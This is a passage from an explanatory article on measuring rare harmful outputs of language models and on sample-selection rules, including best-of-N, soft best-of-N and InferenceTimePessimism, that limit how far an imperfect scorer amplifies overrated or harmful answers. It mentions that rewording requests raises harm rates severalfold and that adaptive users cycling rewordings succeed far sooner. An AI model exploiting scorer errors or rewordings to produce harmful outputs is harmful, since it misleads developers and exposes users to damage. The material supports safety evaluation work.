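(1/m) × the sum of h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

The less safe version produces answer y with probability Q(y), and each such answer counts for P(y)/Q(y). Multiplying the two gives P(y), the real model's probability of producing y. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as the less safe version can produce every harmful answer that the real model can.

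Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the less safe version gives it half of the time. Each harmful answer from the less safe version then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a harmful answer from the real model. About 250 of 500 samples from the less safe version are harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/500, which is the correct one in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5%. Counting harmful answers from the real model directly would take about five million samples to be as precise, and 500 samples would usually contain none.

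In practice, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, not 10,000 times fewer, because harmful answers take many forms and the less safe version doesn't favor them all equally. Suppose the real model gives a second harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, but the less safe version gives it only once in 100,000. A run of 500 samples has a 99.5% chance of missing that answer, which makes the estimate half the true rate. In the remaining runs, the answer counts as 10 and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. Angell and colleagues limit such errors by blending the two versions or by letting the real model finish answers that the less safe version began.

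Their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They then tested sycophancy and hallucination (invented facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

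The comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. For one request, the estimated rate of harmful outputs from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was 5 in a trillion. Ruling out a higher rate by counting would take about 600 billion samples with no harmful output. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even in a test, especially with agents that can act.

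Importance sampling and extrapolation can be used together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that precise estimates for individual events could improve forecasts for large deployments. Angell and colleagues also propose using their own estimates instead of the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' main experiments.

### Changed prompts and adaptive users

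A precise rate for one wording may say little about the next. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safety training. The estimated harm rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. To check this by ordinary sampling, they drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests in the original wording and again in the wording with the highest estimated rate:

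| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Rates from many wordings, taken together, can still be useful for forecasting. When the researchers split the reworded requests at random, the rates in 30% of them predicted the highest rates in the other 70% well. But a random split puts wordings of the same request in both groups, which makes the forecast easier than it would be for new requests.

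Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when users adapt their prompts. Suppose a request succeeds once in a million attempts as first written, but one of 25 rewordings succeeds once in a thousand. On average, a user who repeats the original needs a million attempts, while one who cycles through the rewordings needs at most 25,000, and one who notices which wording gets closest needs fewer. New products can also change the prompts, even if nobody is trying to cause harm.

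Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search through prompts in stages, so they don't need access to a model's internals. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the rate of extreme answers is one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts are artificial sequences of tokens, and the results varied widely depending on how they were generated, so the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

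Eshra and colleagues also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations, can't measure events that are too rare. So developers have to choose between realistic prompts that seldom reveal a rare failure and artificial prompts that reveal it at an unrealistic rate.

### Judge errors in a forecast

Importance sampling doesn't reduce the error from a judge's false alarms. In the earlier example, each harmful answer has a weight of only 0.0002. If the less safe version refuses half as often as the real model, a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 samples, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true rate of 0.01%. Checking the flagged answers with the largest weights first would catch the false alarms that distort the estimate most.

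Extrapolating from the ten highest observed rates brings back the winner's curse. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true base rate of 1%, and researchers draw 100 answers to each. By chance, the highest observed rate will be about 5%, and a line fitted to the top ten will show a dangerous tail that doesn't exist. Drawing new samples for those ten prompts before fitting the line would remove most of this error, but not mistakes the judge makes consistently on the same prompt.

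### Forecasting what a selector will return

Jones and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues all estimate how often harmful outputs occur, but not how a scorer ranks them. To predict how often best-of-N will select a harmful output, a developer also needs the joint distribution of harm and score, meaning how often outputs are harmful at each score.

One way to measure it is to record both the judge's verdict and the score quantile u for every test sample. An output at quantile u becomes N·u^(N−1) times as frequent under best-of-N, so the selection probability for one prompt is approximately

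(1/m) × the sum of h(yᵢ) × N·uᵢ^(N−1).

If the samples come from a less safe version of the model, each term also needs the weight P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ), and the quantiles must still refer to the real model's scores. If the system has a safety filter, the developer must also record which samples the filter accepts and rank only those.

Suppose harmful outputs have a base rate of one in 10,000 and the system draws 100 samples. If the harmful outputs all score near the 90th percentile, the system returns a harmful output about 3 times in 10 million. If they score near the 99.9th percentile, it returns one 0.9% of the time, about 30,000 times as often. Near the top, an error of one percentage point in the quantile can change the estimated rate substantially, so the developer needs thousands of ordinary samples to estimate each harmful output's quantile accurately.

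The test also needs to find enough harmful outputs. If it finds 30 and none scores in the top 1% of all outputs, the rule of three means that up to 10% of harmful outputs could still score that high. If 10% did, best-of-N with 100 samples would make harmful outputs roughly four to ten times as frequent as in single samples, even if the other 90% were never selected.

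## Do gentler selection rules reduce harm without losing good answers?

A developer who doesn't know how harmful outputs score can choose a rule that favors high scores less than best-of-N does. Rare excellent answers then lose the same advantage, because the rule uses only the scores.

If a selection rule never makes any output more than M times as frequent as in single samples, it returns a class of outputs with base rate p at most M × p of the time, whether the class is good or bad. For example, a prompt might have one output in 10,000 that is harmful and scores highest, one in 1,000 that is correct and scores next highest, and the rest useless. Best-of-N with 1,000 samples would return a correct answer 57% of the time and a harmful one 9.5% of the time. A limit of M = 10 would cap these rates at 1% and 0.1%. The loss of good answers is much smaller where they are common, since they need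 little amplification.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws one of the N samples at random, giving higher-scoring samples a higher chance. In the version Khalaf and colleagues use, each sample's chance of being drawn is proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all samples are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

In this example the scorer rates four samples correctly and greatly overrates the fifth:

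| Sample | Score | True quality | Best-of-N | Soft, λ = 1 | Soft, λ = 0.3 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 20% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 20% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0% | 8.9% | 19.9% | 20% |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 20% |
| E | 7 | 2 | 100% | 65.6% | 36.3% | 20% |
| Average true quality | | | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The overrated sample loses about a third of its weight at λ = 1 and almost two thirds at λ = 0.3. The softer setting also beats a random choice, because the other four samples' scores are still useful. But if E really had a quality of 7, best-of-N would score 7.0, while the soft rule would score only 6.5 at λ = 1 and 5.5 at λ = 0.3.

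Unlike best-of-N, this rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If E had scored 20, the rule would return it 97% of the time even at λ = 0.3. Replacing each score with its quantile, which lies between 0 and 1, prevents this because no sample can then have more than e^λ times the weight of another.

### Tuning with known quality

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson as an alternative with only one. The system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. An output at score quantile u becomes

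(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

times as frequent as in single samples. For a given average score quantile, this moves the outputs almost as little as possible from the model's own, with a KL divergence within 0.007 of the minimum. That makes it a cheap substitute for training a separate model at each strength of KL penalty.

Best-of-Poisson protects no better than ordinary best-of-N against rare outputs with the highest scores when both use the same average number of samples. At u = 1, the formula gives μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples. With an average of 100 samples, either method can therefore make the highest-scoring outputs 100 times as frequent. Any protection has to come from choosing a suitable μ.

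Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune chooses the setting for any of these three rules. It needs a set of outputs with both scores and true-quality ratings, and the ratings could come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every request. It converts the scores to quantiles, then searches for the setting at which a slight increase would leave average true quality unchanged. For Soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which score quantile and true quality have zero covariance among the outputs the rule returns. Below that λ, higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better, so a larger λ raises average true quality.

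In Khalaf and colleagues' tests with small trained scorers, Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak quality without the later decline. Where selection did harm from the start, the best λ was zero, which means choosing at random. HedgeTune assumes quality has a single turning point, so if there are several, it may stop at one that isn't the best.

### A limit that doesn't grow with N

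Soft best-of-N multiplies a sample's weight by a fixed factor for each extra point of score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose InferenceTimePessimism, whose weights rise in a straight line instead, as in Wachi and colleagues' rule for filtered samples:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Give each sample the weight max(0, (score − c)/β), with the cutoff c set so that the weights average 1.
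3. Go through samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted sample, or one further sample if none is accepted.

A smaller β favors high scores more strongly, but no output becomes more than 1 + R/β times as frequent, where R is the range of the scores. When R/β = 10, this limit is 11, while exponential weights with λ = 1/β could make an output about 22,000 times as frequent given enough samples.

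Huang and colleagues argue against best-of-N because selection can increase scoring errors. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on single samples. If a selection rule makes outputs at most M times as frequent, the mean squared error can rise at most M-fold, so the root-mean-square error among returned outputs is at most √M × ε. For best-of-N, M equals N. A small N may miss the good answers, but increasing N allows larger errors.

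"Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" proves that, for any N a developer picks, there is a case in which best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by an amount roughly proportional to ε^(2/3). With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism falls short by an amount proportional to ε, which is the best any method can guarantee. Leaving out constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for InferenceTimePessimism. The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism holds for every N above a certain size, so quality can still fall as N grows, but not below a fixed floor. The right β depends on ε and on how common good answers are, and a developer may not know either.

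In the experiments, the advantage appeared mainly with weak scorers. These are some of the results for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 samples, as changes in accuracy compared with a single sample:

| Task and scorer | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU, Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +7.6% | +14.3% |
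| MATH, Llama-RM (3 billion) | +41.7% | +41.5% |

Many of the differences across all tasks and scorers could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the new rule, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β while fixing N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the rules often tie because all these answers are either right or wrong. For such answers, under their theory, best-of-N is close to optimal if N is well chosen.

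### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat two samples with the same score alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) add a second signal, how unfamiliar an answer is to the scorer. They assume that a scorer is least reliable on answers unlike those it normally scores.

One method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the scorer's internal activity on ordinary answers from the language model. Training requires prompts but not labels showing which answers are correct. The predictor's error is small on familiar answers and tends to be large on unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result. This adds about as much computation as the scoring itself.

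Yu and colleagues tested the penalty with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the small OASST scorer. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems, then used it on that task and two harder ones:

| Task | Score alone, best N | Score alone, N = 512 | Score and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
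| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented the decline and gave a better result than best-of-N at its best N. On the harder tasks, ignoring the score and returning the most familiar answer worked best, so using the score made the results worse.

Making the predictor better at reproducing the scorer's activity can lower accuracy. A larger predictor had about half the error of a small one but gave lower accuracy (80.2% against 82.2%), apparently because it could also reproduce the activity caused by unusual answers.

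Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

The penalty can therefore remove bad answers without limiting high scores in general, but only if the bad answers look unusual. A harmful answer in ordinary wording would keep its high score. The penalty might also lower the score of an original proof, much as consensus sampling suppresses a correct answer that only one model finds. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks.

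### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither exponential nor straight-line weights suit every prompt. If very few samples come close to the maximum score, straight-line weights hardly favor them, and the system wastes most of its search. If many samples crowd near the maximum, strong selection among them gains little and risks picking an overrated one. (Hsu and colleagues call this crowding a "heavy tail", which is different from the heavy-tailed scoring errors discussed earlier.)

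Their method scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and looks at roughly the top √N samples. From the gaps between these scores and 1, it calculates a number κ, which is larger when the scores crowd near the maximum. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant, and draws a sample with weights proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) × score/β)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential rule, and at α = 2 it is linear. With β = 0.1, a sample scoring 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.5 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.7 times as likely at α = 2.

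Hsu and colleagues compared the methods with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. As the number of samples grew, Best-of-N and Soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples, a range that includes many practical systems.

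κ is calculated from the scores alone, so it can't distinguish excellent samples near the maximum score from dangerous ones. The spread of the top scores, which Gui and colleagues tested as a predictor of failures, has the same weakness.

### Does best-of-N need replacing?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably than Huang and colleagues do. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success. Huang and colleagues use expected true quality, the average of a numerical value for each answer. Sriraman and Block use win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better than a single sample from the model, with ties counting as half.

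They argue that win rate is closer to practice. People usually compare answers in pairs, and developers train reward models on those comparisons, so a true numerical quality may not exist. They also measure the scorer's error by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change this share or the answer best-of-N picks.

Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall has two parts, one of which grows roughly as N times the share of misranked pairs. The other is the part of the ideal rule's output that would need more than about N-fold amplification, so it shrinks as N grows. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their alternative when measured by win rate.

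That alternative draws N samples and returns a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. No output can then become more than M times as frequent as it is in single samples, and drawing more samples no longer weakens this guarantee. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand is worthless but scores highest, best-of-N with 1,000 samples returns a worthless output 63% of the time. With M = 31, the new rule chooses among the top 33 samples and returns a worthless one only 3% of the time, which raises average quality from 37 to about 95. The developer still has to choose M, and the paper contains proofs but no experiments.

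### Which objective fits rare severe harm?

Win rate counts a disastrous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly worse answer. A system that always returns an answer better than 90% of the model's outputs has a win rate of 90%. A second system that returns a disastrous answer 1% of the time, and otherwise one better than 95% of outputs, has a win rate of about 94%, so it looks better. But if an ordinary answer's quality is its percentile, from 0 to 100, and a disaster counts as −10,000, the first system's expected quality is 90 and the second's is about −6.

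Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proofs against best-of-N use rare outputs with extreme values, which barely affect win rate. Those outputs matter when the harm is severe, so expected quality is then a better objective than win rate. But expected quality works only if the scores reflect how bad the harm is, and a scorer trained on pairwise preferences may not produce such scores.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee is also weak for very rare harm. If one output in a million causes a loss of 10,000 that the scorer misses completely, ε is at least 10, although the expected loss from a single sample is only 0.01. Limiting amplification directly gives a tighter bound. If selection can make these outputs at most 10 times as likely (M = 10), the expected loss from them is at most 0.1.

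A developer can choose M on this basis. Three million harmless samples put the base rate below about one in a million with 95% confidence. If the developer can accept one harmful output in 100,000, M can be as high as 10. For rules with that limit, the average score percentile of the returned output is:

| Rule | Average score percentile |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N on quantiles, λ = 10, many samples | 90.0 |
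| Best-of-Poisson, 10 samples on average | 90.1 |
| Best-of-N, 10 samples | 90.9 |
| Straight-line weights on quantiles, many samples | 93.3 |
| Random choice from the top tenth, many samples | 95.0 |

Best-of-N with 100 samples would select answers that average about the 99th percentile by score. If quality rises steadily with the score, the top-tenth rule gives up only about four percentile points in exchange for a limit ten times as strict. But for a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples on average, the highest possible chance of selection falls from 9.5% to 1%. None of these rules can avoid that loss, so tasks with a reliable checker should use the checker instead.

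### Choosing a smaller N

The simplest remedy is to keep best-of-N but draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues measured the gain from this in their split-half tests, where they lowered N from 32 only when the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average.

Capping N raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68) across all 65 task-scorer combinations. The whole average gain came from the six at-risk code-generation combinations, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points. Soft best-of-N with rank-based weights raised accuracy by 0.68 points overall and also by 9.2 points in those six. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, so the gentler rule had no clear advantage over a smaller N. However, the cap requires answers whose correctness is known.

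Many companies have only a log of one answer per prompt and its outcome, such as a user's rating. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a log to estimate the outcomes best-of-N would produce. The method draws extra samples for each prompt to find the logged answer's score quantile u, then weights the recorded outcome by N·u^(N−1). With N = 32, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 23, and one at the median gets almost none.

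Schweisthal and colleagues make the estimate more precise by also predicting the outcome of the answers that best-of-N would choose, then using the weighted log to correct those predictions. The correction works even when the predictions are poor. In one simulation with N = 256, predictions alone were off by 0.37 on average, and the corrected estimate by 0.003. Any single estimate was still imprecise, because at N = 256 nearly all the weight falls on the top 2% of answers, or about 20 in a log of 1,000. The 95% interval was 0.46 wide, compared with 0.05 at N = 8.

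Their more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, accounts for this uncertainty. For each N, it calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over a single sample, adjusted for comparing many values of N. It picks the N with the highest limit, or stays with one sample if no limit is above zero. With a large enough log, the developer can cap the chance of choosing an N that lowers average quality. On GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B and the OASST scorer, Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimate.

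"Harmful" here means worse on average than a single sample. If a type of output has a base rate of one in 10,000, a log of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. If the rule then sets N to 32 and those outputs score highest, they become almost 32 times as frequent. A developer concerned about severe harm therefore needs a separate limit on amplification, based on a safety test large enough to bound the base rate.
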